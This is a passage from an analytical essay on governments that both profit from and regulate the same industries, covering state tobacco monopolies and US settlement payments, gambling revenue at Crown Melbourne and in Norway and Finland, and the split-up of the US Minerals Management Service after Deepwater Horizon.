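The telephone study is the best evidence on whether separation works. EU law already required governments that owned telephone companies to keep regulation separate from control of the company, but Edwards and Waverman still found higher fees where the state was a large owner. The fees were closer to normal where the regulator had more protection from the government as a whole. Moving the Intel shares from Commerce to the Treasury would remove the most direct conflict, but the president would still be in charge of both departments.

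The study does not show which protections matter most. Edwards and Waverman got similar results when they left out any one of the 12 features. Some protections may also have drawbacks. A regulator funded by the industry depends less on ministers but may depend more on the companies. Formal rules are an incomplete measure of independence. Britain's regulator scored slightly below average, although most experts considered it the EU's model of independence.

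Research on electricity distributors in Latin America offers similar evidence. Companies in more corrupt places tend to be less efficient, but the link is weaker where an independent agency regulates them. This suggests that such agencies can limit political interference in general, but it does not directly show that they stop governments from favouring their own companies.

The United States later separated revenue collection from safety regulation in offshore oil by breaking up the agency that had both collected royalties and inspected rigs. In GM's case, the owner and the safety regulator were already in different departments. That may have protected NHTSA from Treasury pressure, but the agency still lacked the trained staff it needed to recognise the defect.

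## Tobacco monopolies and tobacco settlement payments

Tobacco regulation mainly aims to make people smoke less, so a government that earns money from cigarettes may lose some of it when its health policy works. At least 17 countries, plus Taiwan, own stakes in tobacco companies, and those companies make more than half of the world's cigarettes, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). American states own no cigarette makers but have received yearly payments from them since a 1998 legal settlement.

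### China's regulator and its cigarette company

The China National Tobacco Corporation had 96% of China's cigarette market in 2022, when smokers there bought about 2.46 trillion cigarettes, according to The Examination's *China Tobacco by the numbers*. Its regulator is the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration. TobaccoTactics' *China National Tobacco Corporation* describes the two as essentially one organisation, in which the administration makes the strategic decisions and the corporation carries them out. Zhang Jianmin leads both, as director of the administration and general manager of the corporation, according to GMT8 Press' *The Yunnan Provincial Government held a working meeting* (2026).

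The administration also belongs to a group of eight government bodies that China set up in 2007 to carry out the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty. Amei Zhang, an analyst quoted in Rossel's *The Contortionists*, notes that the people who make and sell cigarettes therefore help decide how to discourage smoking.

The profits and taxes of China's tobacco industry reached a record of more than 1.65 trillion yuan ($243.5 billion) in 2025, up 3.5% from 2024, the South China Morning Post reported. The treasury may have received a little less, because a company can keep part of its profit. NDTV puts the sum at roughly 7% of government revenue, nearly as much as China says it spends on defence.

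Some evidence suggests that the company has used its position to weaken health policy. Chongqing, a municipality of 32 million people, was about to ban indoor smoking in public places when Zhang Jianmin intervened in August 2020, according to The Examination's *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*. China has also routinely sent three or more of the company's employees to meetings on the treaty and let the company weaken the treaty's Chinese translation.

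### Japan's compulsory shareholding

The Japan Tobacco Inc. Act requires the Japanese government to keep more than a third of the shares in Japan Tobacco, a former state monopoly that now sells Winston and Camel cigarettes in many countries. In 2011, parliament lowered the minimum from half so that the government could sell shares to help pay for earthquake reconstruction. The finance minister holds the shares, and the finance ministry also oversees the tobacco business under a second law. One of that law's stated purposes is stable tax revenue.

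By 2020 Japan had not adopted any of the treaty's main measures at the highest level. *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey* calls the government's shareholding the likely reason but does not test this. Tobacco taxes may matter more than the shares. According to WHO data cited by Rossel, they brought Japan about $17.8 billion a year, far more than the government received in dividends.

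The shareholding may have a clearer effect on Japan's diplomacy. Japan's foreign ministry has complained about higher taxes in Bangladesh that hurt Japan Tobacco's international business. That business has also lobbied Japanese embassies in at least seven countries to promote it, according to the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* from STOP, an anti-tobacco watchdog. But governments also lobby abroad for companies in which they own no shares.

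### Conflict or opportunity?

Rossel summarises three views of state-owned tobacco companies set out by Scott Hogg, a doctor who co-wrote one of the few papers on them. The first is that any government that profits from cigarettes will resist policies that reduce smoking, so it should sell its tobacco company. The second is that the harm comes from having the same body sell cigarettes and set policy on smoking, and that a government can limit the harm by separating the two jobs. The third is that ownership is an opportunity, because a state that controls the supply of cigarettes could order its company to sell fewer.

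The evidence on privatisation is mostly discouraging. Cigarette consumption rose sharply in several former Soviet countries after they sold their monopolies without first passing effective tobacco laws. Private owners had more reason to advertise and expand than state managers did. Ethiopia may be an exception. It sold shares in its monopoly to Japan Tobacco's international arm in 2017 and later passed a strong tobacco law, according to *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference*. The sale removed the Ethiopian government's conflict of interest but gave the Japanese government, a shareholder in Japan Tobacco, an indirect stake in Ethiopian tobacco sales.

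Thailand is the main example of separating state ownership from tobacco policy. The state owns the Tobacco Authority of Thailand but excludes it from the committee that sets tobacco policy. Thailand has raised cigarette taxes and required graphic warnings and plain packaging. The company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022, but some of those sales may have gone to its main competitor, Philip Morris International, so smoking may have fallen by less. Rossel adds that Thailand was expected to miss the WHO's target of cutting smoking by 30% by 2025.

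Supporters of the third view point to the state alcohol shops of Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. These monopolies limit the number of outlets, keep short opening hours and offer no discounts, and people in those countries drink much less than the EU average. A cigarette company with similar orders would have to treat falling sales as a success, and the finance ministry would have to be willing to plan for the lost income.

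### Countries with and without a state producer

*A longitudinal analysis of MPOWER implementation, 2008-2018* (Hagen, Heydari and Hammal, 2022) scored 195 countries out of 34 on measures such as smoking bans, health warnings, advertising bans and taxes. The table combines these scores with The Examination's list of state owners, leaving out Taiwan, which has no score. The last column gives each country's rank among the 100 in STOP's index, where first place means the least industry interference in policy.

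| Country | Score in 2008 | Score in 2018 | Place for interference, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 24 | 31 | 24 |
| Vietnam | 21 | 29 | 32 |
| China | 19 | 24 | 79 |
| Japan | 20 | 23 | 96 |
| Average of 17 state owners | 20.1 | 24.2 | 59 (14 countries) |
| Average of all countries | 18.8 | 23.9 | 50.5 |
| United States (no state producer) | 18 | 25 | 98 |

States that own tobacco companies had slightly higher scores than the average country in both years, but they improved by 4.1 points while the average country improved by 5.1. They also did somewhat worse on interference, though with only 14 countries the difference could easily be due to chance.

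A 2020 report by Daniel Malan and Brett Hamilton found "no clear differences" in health policy between countries with and without significant state ownership of tobacco companies, according to PR Newswire's *Conflicts Among State-Owned Global Tobacco Companies and Governments Impede Tobacco Control Efforts* (2020). A foundation financed by Philip Morris International paid for the report. The report recommends that state monopolies develop alternatives to cigarettes, and Philip Morris International has invested heavily in such alternatives.

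These comparisons make it unlikely that state ownership always leads to weak tobacco laws, but they cannot rule out an effect in particular countries. The averages give Malawi the same weight as China, which makes nearly half the world's cigarettes, and a small shareholding the same weight as a full monopoly. The policy scores also rely heavily on national reports and may miss poor enforcement. Governments without a state producer are under pressure too, since they usually collect tobacco taxes and face lobbying from private producers.

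### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has been in force since 2005, and nearly all the governments that own tobacco companies have joined it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The guidelines for applying the article address state-owned companies separately, though the treaty itself does not.

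Under the guidelines, governments should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other tobacco company and give it no special benefits. They should keep it out of health policy and its executives out of their treaty delegations. These rules apply the usual principle of separating ownership from regulation. The guidelines let a government keep its investment as long as the investment does not prevent it from fully carrying out the treaty.

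Malan (2020), in *Behind a smokescreen*, calls this circular. To carry out the treaty in full, a government must protect its policies from the industry's interests, which Malan thinks it cannot do while it is part of the industry. This goes too far, because a health ministry can make decisions without the company's involvement even if the finance ministry owns the company, as Thailand has largely managed to do. The guidelines' larger weakness is that they are not binding, so China could ignore them without penalty.

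### How the 1998 settlement pays American states

In the 1990s, American states sued the cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest companies in November 1998. The companies agreed to pay those 46 states every year in perpetuity, and the payments were estimated to total $206 billion by 2025, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

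The yearly total starts from a fixed national amount, which rises with inflation by at least 3% a year. The agreement then reduces it by 0.98% for each 1% drop in the original companies' US cigarette shipments since 1997, so a 40% drop lowers the payment by 39.2%. Like the US government's share of Nvidia's China sales, the payments depend more on how much the companies sell than on how much they earn.

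Each state receives a fixed percentage of the national total. If a state with a tenth of the country's smokers cut its own smoking by 10%, national sales would fall by 1%, and the state's payment would fall by only about 1%. The state would keep all the savings on its hospital bills. A single state therefore has little financial reason to protect cigarette sales within its borders, although all the states share an interest in keeping the companies solvent.

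The tobacco settlement also gives states a reason to protect the companies that signed it from new competitors. When those companies lose customers to manufacturers that did not sign, the states' payments can fall. A state can avoid the reduction by enforcing a law that makes those manufacturers pay a similar amount per cigarette into escrow.

Many states sold investors bonds backed by future settlement payments. This gives a state cash at once, and if smoking falls faster than expected, the investors bear the loss unless the state has guaranteed the bonds. Borrowing can therefore reduce a state's financial interest in cigarette sales, but before selling bonds, a state needs investors to believe that the companies will keep paying.

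In spring 2003, several states planned to raise money by selling bonds backed by tobacco settlement payments. According to a press article reposted by Reclaim Democracy, California planned to sell $2 billion of these bonds to help cover its deficit, and New York planned a $4.2 billion sale backed partly by income tax. Kansas planned a $175 million sale, which would have filled a $105 million gap in its budget. A court in Illinois then put the settlement payments in doubt.

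### The Illinois appeal bond

In March 2003 Judge Nicholas Byron ruled in *Price v. Philip Morris* that the company had misled smokers about the dangers of "light" cigarettes. He ordered it to pay $10.1 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages to the State of Illinois. Illinois law required the company to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal, so that the smokers could collect if they won the appeal. Philip Morris warned the states that it was "presently uncertain" whether it could make its next settlement payment.

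The payment, due on 15 April, came to about $2.6 billion, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

In early April, 37 attorneys general asked Byron to lower the bond. Many of their offices had sued the same company a few years before. In their brief, they asked for an amount that would protect the Illinois smokers without endangering the payments. They denied that they were helping Philip Morris and said they were defending "innocent third parties", meaning the states and the people who used programmes that the payments supported. They argued that a missed payment would cause "a substantial, immediate, and unexpected revenue shortfall", and that bankrupting the company would defeat the bond's purpose, because the smokers might then collect less.

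Oklahoma's attorney general, Drew Edmondson, asked the court to consider the "fiscal problems of sister states", many of which had already budgeted the settlement money, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*. The attorneys general also told Philip Morris that they would sue if it did not pay, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*.

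Byron cut the bond in mid-April to a $6 billion note plus four payments of $200 million. An appeals court ruled in July that he had no power to do so, and he restored the $12 billion bond in August, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*. The Illinois Supreme Court lowered the bond again in September and threw out the entire judgment in December 2005.

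The attorneys general gave the payments as their reason, so outsiders do not have to infer that money influenced them. It is less clear that they acted wrongly, because defending a state's finances is part of their job and they did not ask the court in their brief to change the verdict or any health rule. There was also a reason to lower the bond that had nothing to do with state income. FindLaw's *Why the huge recent jury verdict in a tobacco case may be* argued that a company should be able to appeal without going bankrupt first, and noted that about eight states already capped such bonds at between $25 million and $100 million.

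Others doubted that the company was in such danger. Jeffrey Harris, an economist who testified for the smokers, told the judge that Philip Morris could raise its prices to pay for the bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* accused the states of breaking their promise to spend the payments on preventing smoking. The brief claimed that more than half of the 2003 money went to public health programmes, but those programmes included general medical care for the poor.

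The size of the payments does not predict which states signed. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, and was preparing its bond sale, but it did not sign. Oklahoma, whose attorney general led the effort, expected only $27 million. Illinois did not sign either, but it had $3 billion to gain from the verdict.

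### Taxes that raise income while reducing smoking

Even if the settlement made states want more smoking, the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to about 11% in 2023. Nearly every state has raised its cigarette tax since 2000. The settlement itself probably reduced smoking, because the companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed it.

States could raise these taxes without losing money because many smokers keep buying when the price goes up. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price increase reduces cigarette sales by about 4%. Suppose a state sells 100 million packs a year at $8 each, including $2 of state tax, and collects $200 million. If it raises the tax to $3 and the price rises 12.5% to $9, sales fall about 5% to 95 million packs. The state then collects $285 million.

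More generally, a small tax increase brings in more money as long as

(t / p) × e < 1,

where t is the tax on a pack, p is its price, and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In the example the left side is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1, so the state could raise the tax much further before its income fell. But e can be much larger if smokers can easily buy smuggled cigarettes or drive to a cheaper state. If it is 2 and tax makes up 60% of the price, the left side is 1.2, and a higher tax loses money.

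A government's interest in revenue also conflicts with public health when a policy reduces smoking without charging smokers. Smoking bans, graphic warnings and free courses for people who want to quit cost the treasury the tax on every pack that smokers no longer buy. The state may save on health care, but often decades later. A government that wanted revenue would therefore favour taxes over these measures, even where they reduced smoking more.

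A government that owns the tobacco producer receives the producer's profit as well as the tax. If a state monopoly pays a higher tax out of its profits and leaves the shop price unchanged, money only moves between public accounts and smoking does not fall. China's monopoly did this after a tax increase in 2009. Prices rose after the 2015 increase, and wholesale cigarette sales in the first month were 15.9% lower than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *China urged to raise tobacco taxes as health costs outpace industry revenue* (2026). The first month's drop may exaggerate the lasting effect.

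China has not raised the tax since, and a pack still costs only about $3. A government interested only in revenue would probably have charged more, so China's dependence on tobacco money cannot fully explain the low price. Jobs, tobacco farmers and provincial politics may also contribute to it. At a meeting in March 2026, the governor of Yunnan, a major tobacco-growing province, thanked the monopoly administration for its long-term support of the local economy.

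Other governments also leave money uncollected. *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts* (Hefler, 2024) summarises research which found that changes in tobacco taxes between 2014 and 2020 reduced cigarette consumption worldwide by 3.27%, whereas the best tax policies could have reduced it by 20.74%. STOP's 2025 index lists at least ten governments that delayed or abandoned tax increases after the industry objected. Only three of them (Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia) own part of a tobacco company.

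## Gambling revenue and gambling regulation

A government can raise cigarette taxes, reduce smoking and still collect more money. This is much harder with gambling, because a large part of the revenue comes from people who gamble harmfully. A rule that stops them losing more than they can afford also reduces the income of whoever taxes or owns the operator.

### How much of the money comes from harmful gambling

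A study for the US state of Connecticut provides one of the better recent estimates. According to CT Mirror (2024), the research firm Gemini found that 1.8% of residents have gambling problems and supply 21.5% of the revenue from legal gambling. Their share ranges from 12.4% of lottery revenue to 51% of sports betting revenue. Another 4.9% of residents are at risk of developing a problem, and the two groups together supply nearly 71% of legal gambling revenue.

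On these figures, the average resident with a gambling problem supplies almost 40 times as much revenue as the average resident who neither has a gambling problem nor is in the at-risk group. If a loss limit halved what people with gambling problems lost, and nobody else changed their behaviour, revenue would fall by about 11%. If it also halved the at-risk group's losses, revenue would fall by about 35%.

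The lower figure is the safer measure of income from harmful gambling, because many at-risk gamblers never develop a serious problem. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, cites a Finnish study with a similar result, in which the 2.8% of people with gambling problems accounted for 18.8% of spending. Half of all spending came from 4.2% of gamblers, but only 29% of these heavy spenders had a gambling problem, so a regulator cannot assume that everyone who loses a lot is being harmed.

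Economists sometimes call gambling taxes "painless" because nobody has to gamble, as *The Winners and the Losers* notes in its study of Finland. The word fits occasional lottery players much better than the people who supply most of the money. This concentration of losses also affects which protections a government is likely to choose. *Self-exclusion from gambling* argues that both state and commercial operators are reluctant to accept strict limits, and that schemes in which gamblers ban themselves cost the industry little. A government that wanted to protect its revenue could adopt such a scheme and still appear to be protecting gamblers.

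### What the inquiry into Crown Melbourne found

Crown Melbourne runs the only casino in the Australian state of Victoria, and the state taxes its gambling revenue. In February 2021, after an inquiry in New South Wales had found money laundering at the casino, Victoria set up its own public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence.

The royal commission called Crown's conduct "disgraceful". The company had dealt with gambling tour operators who had links to organised crime. It had helped wealthy Chinese customers bring in up to A$160 million for gambling by recording the money as payment for hotel services. It had bullied the state's gambling regulator and given it false information. Staff had encouraged vulnerable customers to keep gambling when they could not afford it, while the company advertised its approach to problem gambling as the best in the world.

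Crown also cheated the treasury. In 2011 it began lowering its casino tax with deductions that its own lawyers thought were probably not allowed, and it hid from the regulator what the deductions were for. It repaid more than A$61.5 million, including interest, after the royal commission exposed the scheme. Even a government that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to catch this sooner, so weak supervision probably explains part of what went wrong.

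Victorian law requires a casino operator to be a "suitable person", with a good reputation for character, honesty and integrity. *Suitability and the public interest*, a chapter of the royal commission's report, sets out six basic duties, such as obeying the law and not exploiting gamblers. Crown had breached almost all of them over more than a decade, so the commission found it unsuitable.

### Why the casino stayed open

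The usual penalty for an unsuitable operator was to lose its licence, at least temporarily. During the hearings, lawyers for Crown's directors wrote to the responsible minister to argue against this. They warned that cancellation could threaten more than 11,000 jobs and lead banks to call in the company's loans.

The royal commission rejected most of this. It reasoned that a profitable casino would find a buyer and that most of the staff would probably keep working there. But it accepted that the casino might close for a while during a change of operator. A closure would hurt nearby hotels, restaurants and shops, and the pandemic had already weakened the state's economy.

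The inquiry therefore advised against immediate cancellation, for two main reasons. Cancellation risked significant harm to the economy and to innocent third parties. The inquiry also believed that Crown could reform, and considered this reason more important. Crown had already replaced most of its directors and senior managers. The government had also instructed the inquiry to consider how its recommendations would affect the state's finances, and the inquiry wrote that this too favoured giving Crown one more chance.

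A neutral regulator would also count the losses of hotels and their workers. Considering the state's finances separately risks the double counting described earlier, but there is little sign that this happened. The royal commission described harms mainly to tourism, local businesses and employment, and a new operator would have kept paying casino tax.

The New South Wales inquiry found Crown's parent company unfit to be involved in a new Sydney casino but also described how it could become fit. That casino had not yet started operating, so New South Wales had no casino tax from it to lose. The similarity to the advice in Victoria suggests that an inquiry could offer Crown a second chance even when the state did not depend on existing revenue from the casino. But New South Wales could keep the gambling floor closed while Crown reformed, whereas Victoria let an unsuitable company continue to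 run a casino under supervision.

In 1983 an inquiry by Xavier Connor recommended that Victoria's law include a power to cancel casino licences, but Connor doubted that the power would be as effective as it seemed. Witnesses had told him that governments would worry about tourism, jobs and the economy when the time came to use it.

### A contract that made safety rules expensive

In 2014 the state promised to pay Crown up to A$200 million in each parliamentary term as compensation for certain new restrictions, as the royal commission explains in *Limitations on government action*. These restrictions included lower maximum bets, changes to the loyalty scheme and most forms of compulsory pre-commitment, which makes gamblers set limits before they play. The state also promised not to raise casino taxes, or cancel the licence on public interest grounds, without Crown's consent. The same deal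 extended Crown's licence to 2050 in return for payments to the state that began with A$250 million.

Without such a contract, a rule that reduced Crown's profits would have cost the government only part of the loss, through lower tax revenue. Under the contract, the government could also have to cover much of Crown's share. It also meant that a later government would have to pay for protecting gamblers after an earlier one had taken the A$250 million. The royal commission recommended cancelling these obligations wherever Crown's misconduct was a reason for the new restriction.

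### Fines and the 2024 licence decision

The state appointed a special manager for two years, with the power to give Crown's board binding orders. After that, Crown would automatically lose its licence unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that the company had become suitable. Officials could therefore no longer keep the casino open by putting off a difficult decision.

The regulator also planned how another operator could take over, and Crown paid for the work. This made the threat of cancellation more credible, because a quick handover would have avoided much of the economic harm that had worried the royal commission.

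Before the inquiry, the regulator could fine a casino no more than A$1 million in a disciplinary case. Afterwards it fined Crown A$250 million, including A$120 million for letting people gamble for too long and in prohibited ways, according to the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024). Crown also paid a A$450 million penalty in a case brought by AUSTRAC, the federal anti-money-laundering agency. Large fines do not rule out a revenue motive, because fines bring in money, while closing a casino interrupts its tax payments.

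New rules on slot machines are better evidence that Victoria was willing to lose revenue. Since December 2023, Australian residents have needed a registered card to play the casino's machines and have had to set limits in advance. The state had once promised to compensate Crown for similar restrictions.

In March 2024 the regulator decided that Crown was suitable again. The investment firm Blackstone had bought its parent company, most of the casino's directors were now independent, and the special manager had found no repeat of the earlier systemic failures. These are good reasons, but in considering the public interest the regulator examined only whether the public could trust the casino's operations, not whether Victoria should have a casino. It also noted that one purpose of the casino law is to promote tourism, employment and economic development, so some of the conflict between promoting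 the casino and restraining it comes from the law itself.

### Norway removes its slot machines

Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in 2001, many of them in shops, shopping centres and bus stations. A player could lose more than $60 a minute on one, according to Fekjaer (2022). More than 100 private companies operated the machines on behalf of humanitarian organisations and other charities, which received part of the revenue (TILEC, 2007).

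In 2003 Norway's parliament gave the state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, the exclusive right to run slot machines. The private operators challenged the law in court, which delayed the change for several years. In July 2006 the government banned machines from accepting banknotes, and a year later it removed all private machines. Norsk Tipping replaced them with about a fifth as many terminals, mostly from 2009. Players must use a personal card, and the system stops them when their losses reach a fixed limit.

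Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, used twice-yearly telephone surveys of about 28,000 people in total to follow the change. They also collected figures on revenue, calls to the national gambling helpline and the number of people with gambling problems:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who had played slot machines or the new terminals in the past year | 18.7% (2005–2007) | 1.5% (2008–2013) |
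| Total gambling revenue | NOK 11.7 billion (2005) | NOK 7.9 billion (2008) |
| Calls to the helpline | 2,100 (2005) | 657 (2008) |
| Moderate-risk and problem gamblers | 5.5% (2005) | 3.6% (2008) |

Slot machines had earned 45% of all gambling revenue in 2005, or about NOK 5.3 billion. Total revenue fell by NOK 3.8 billion, so growth in other gambling replaced only a little over a quarter of the slot machine revenue, at least at first. Calls to the helpline fell by nearly 70%, about twice the percentage drop in revenue, which suggests that the reform particularly helped people who had been gambling harmfully.

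Slot machine players also made up a smaller share of Norwegians seeking treatment for gambling after the reform, falling from a majority to a third, according to Science Norway. Their share could have fallen without their number falling, if more people sought help for other kinds of gambling.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people selected for the June 2010 survey took part, and Engebø works for Norway's gambling regulator. Gambling also became less common in Sweden and Denmark, which did not make the same change, although it declined more gradually in Sweden. But a general decline cannot easily explain such a sudden fall in helpline calls.

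The improvement did not fully last. Moderate-risk and problem gamblers made up 3.0% of the population in 2013 and 4.5% in 2019, though the surveys used somewhat different methods. Online gambling was growing, and in 2014 Norsk Tipping had launched its own online casino games, with compulsory loss limits. The company wanted to draw Norwegians away from foreign websites, but a state that wanted more revenue might have launched the same games. The share of people who played such games rose from 1.6% in 2008–2013 to 5.6% in 2014–2018, while the share using foreign sites stayed about the same.

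### Why Norway accepted the loss

A Norsk Tipping employee told WSHU (2025) that state ownership lets the company concentrate on preventing problem gambling. The company's loss limits support this claim, but they do not show that the state willingly gave up its own income in 2007. Norsk Tipping had not operated slot machines before 2003, according to the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2010), which enforces European single-market rules in Norway. Private operators and charities lost most of the revenue, and the state company gained a new business.

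Charities such as the Red Cross could have been powerful opponents of the reform, but they received compensation for lost revenue, so the government did not have to persuade them to accept permanent cuts for the sake of gamblers. In an overview of Norwegian gambling policy, Rossow lists this compensation among the likely reasons the restrictions were politically feasible, along with media coverage of gambling problems.

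European law also gave Norway a reason to keep its new terminals restricted. A state monopoly keeps foreign companies from offering the same service, so the government had to justify it. In *EFTA Surveillance Authority v The Kingdom of Norway*, the EFTA Court considered whether the monopoly had legitimate aims and whether Norway pursued them consistently. European courts accept preventing addiction as a justification, but not raising money. If Norsk Tipping had filled the shops with machines as aggressive as the old ones, Norway would have found the monopoly much harder to defend.

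### Finland and the recipients of gambling money

In Finland, the state monopoly Veikkaus had 89% of a gambling market worth about €2 billion in 2018, according to *Strengthening channeling policy*. The monopoly's legal purpose was to prevent harm, but for decades its profits also paid for sports, culture, and health and social organisations. Finland earmarked the money for these purposes instead of putting it into the general budget. *Public opinions and attitudes toward a state monopoly* describes the resulting controversy over a company that both sells gambling and funds social organisations.

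When gambling revenue is earmarked for particular organisations, they notice if it falls. Suppose a new loss limit reduces gambling income by €100 million. That is about 0.1% of a general budget of €80 billion, and no school or hospital can tell whether it would have received the money. If the €100 million would instead have been split equally among 1,000 organisations, each loses €100,000 and knows why. Their staff, members and volunteers then have a reason to oppose the limit, just as households might oppose a safety rule that cut their yearly dividend from an AI fund. The gamblers who would benefit from the limit are less likely to campaign, partly because many are ashamed of their losses.

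These organisations are also popular, so they can make gambling more respectable. *‘Playing to extinction’* reports that some researchers call such funding an "alibi" for gambling. In Hong Kong, for example, the Jockey Club, which runs the city's legal betting, has funded a centre for suicide prevention research since 2002. The centre may do excellent work, but it would risk its funding if it campaigned for rules that reduced the club's income.

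Local governments can develop a similar interest. When Veikkaus invited municipalities to compete for Finland's second casino in 2016, more than 30 applied. Tampere won, although its council had not discussed the possible harms, according to *Problematic gambling in municipal social work in Tampere, Finland*. Veikkaus expected most customers to be from Finland, so local people would suffer much of the harm. In 2023 responsibility for health and social services moved from municipalities to larger counties. The city could therefore benefit from the casino while another authority treated people who gambled too much there.

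Earmarking did not prevent Finland from tightening its rules. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* recounts that in 2019 people who had experienced gambling problems started a petition to remove slot machines from public places, and the interior minister supported looking into the idea. Veikkaus then reduced the number of machines. As its profits fell, the government used other public money to replace much of the funding that recipients lost. As in Norway, compensation made stricter rules easier for these organisations to accept.

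Since 2024 the organisations' grants have come from the general budget, so a fall in gambling no longer automatically reduces them. The organisations have less reason to defend Veikkaus, but they must now compete with every other use of public money. The government soon cut grants to health and social organisations as part of a wider savings programme. It might have made these cuts under the old system too, but recipients elsewhere could reasonably see them as a reason to keep earmarked funding.

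Finland has also decided to let private companies apply for licences for online betting and casino games from 2027, while Veikkaus keeps its monopoly on lotteries and slot machines. The main argument for licensing was that many Finns already gambled on foreign websites outside Finnish control. The earlier budget reform had weakened opposition to stricter limits, and it probably made this change easier too, because sports clubs and charities no longer had to fear that private competitors would reduce their grants. Competition may not help gamblers, since *Public opinions and attitudes toward a state monopoly* cites a review that found problem gambling was as common under monopolies as under licensing, or less common.

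## Offshore drilling royalties and safety inspection in one agency

Finland made stricter gambling rules easier to accept by changing where the money went. The United States tried to fix a similar conflict in offshore oil by breaking up an agency. Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their production and inspected their rigs. The department split MMS into three after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and merged two of the three in July 2026.

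### A small agency with a large income

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in January 1982. Most of the money it collected came from royalties, which work like a revenue share because each company pays a fixed percentage of the value of the oil and gas it produces. Companies also bid for leases at auction and paid rent on them. The Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* puts MMS's total collections by 2010 at more than $210 billion, or about $7.5 billion a year. Royalties on oil and gas from federal land and waters exceeded $9 billion in the 2009 fiscal year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

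MMS was a small agency, with fewer than 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 offshore facilities, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2018). The number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico had grown from 65 in 1985 to more than 600 in 2009. The best guide to MMS's budget is a figure for its immediate successor. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate the disaster, reported that inspection fees of about $10 million covered 3% of the successor's budget, which implies a total of roughly $330 million.

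### What the commission found

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing BP's Macondo well, 49 miles off Louisiana in about 5,000 feet of water, when oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven workers died. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* gives an estimate of 4.9 million barrels for the spill, almost 20 times what the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in Alaska in 1989.

In its January 2011 report, the commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that had made the well more dangerous. Each had a safer alternative, and seven saved time. MMS was involved in only one of the nine, when it approved BP's plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the sea floor.

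The commission's criticism of MMS mostly concerned earlier years. A 1978 law required the government to develop offshore oil quickly while protecting workers and the environment. According to the commission, demand for lease revenue and pressure from oil companies together often led MMS to favour development. The commission's co-chair Bob Graham, a former senator, went further, saying the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

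The commission's main examples give only limited support to Graham's version:

| What MMS was trying to do | What happened | Effect on government income |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies adopt a documented safety management system | Companies opposed it under several administrations, and the rule came only in September 2010 | Little direct effect |
| Collect more data on accidents | The White House budget office agreed with companies that reporting would cost too much, and MMS gave up | Little direct effect |
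| Review drilling plans and permits | Companies persuaded politicians to shorten the reviews | Royalties arrive sooner |
| Revise how companies value oil for royalties | Companies blocked the new rules | Probably a loss |

Only the shorter reviews clearly helped the treasury. The fight over valuation suggests that revenue did not come first, because an agency that put revenue first and had political backing would have won it. The commission also mentions a drafting mistake in offshore leases that was costing the government tens of billions of dollars. In 1998 and 1999, MMS left out a clause that would have ended a royalty exemption once oil prices rose.

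### Revenue and the other causes

A safety delay costs the government less than an oilfield's yearly royalties suggest, because the oil stays in the ground and can be sold later. Suppose a field will pay $1 billion in royalties and a stricter review delays it by a year. At 5% interest and an unchanged oil price, the government loses about $48 million in present value. A permanent rule that makes drilling more expensive costs the government more, because companies will bid less for leases. Accidents also reduce its income. The government halted all deepwater drilling for months after the Deepwater Horizon spill, so an agency concerned with long-term revenue would have wanted better inspections.

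A desire for royalties does not easily explain the shortage of money. Doubling the number of inspectors, at an assumed $200,000 each, would have cost about $12 million a year, just over 0.1 percent of the 2009 royalties. Yet the commission found that the budget for leasing and regulation had stayed flat or fallen over 20 years while deepwater production boomed. Congress set that budget, and MMS needed its permission to spend royalties on inspectors.

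Weak expertise was a separate problem. Oil companies had begun to hire contractors for much of the work of keeping wells safe, but MMS still regulated mainly the company that held the lease. Its engineers could not easily judge new deepwater methods, and the commission proposed paying their successors on the higher salary scale used for nuclear regulators. Officials who do not understand a danger may miss it whether or not the government earns money from the company, as with the ignition switches at General Motors.

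Politicians also wanted oil production for reasons other than revenue. In 1995 Congress gave up income to encourage drilling by exempting many new deepwater leases from royalties on the first oil they produced. Presidents of both parties wanted less imported oil, and Gulf states wanted jobs, so MMS would have faced pressure to approve wells even if it had collected no revenue.

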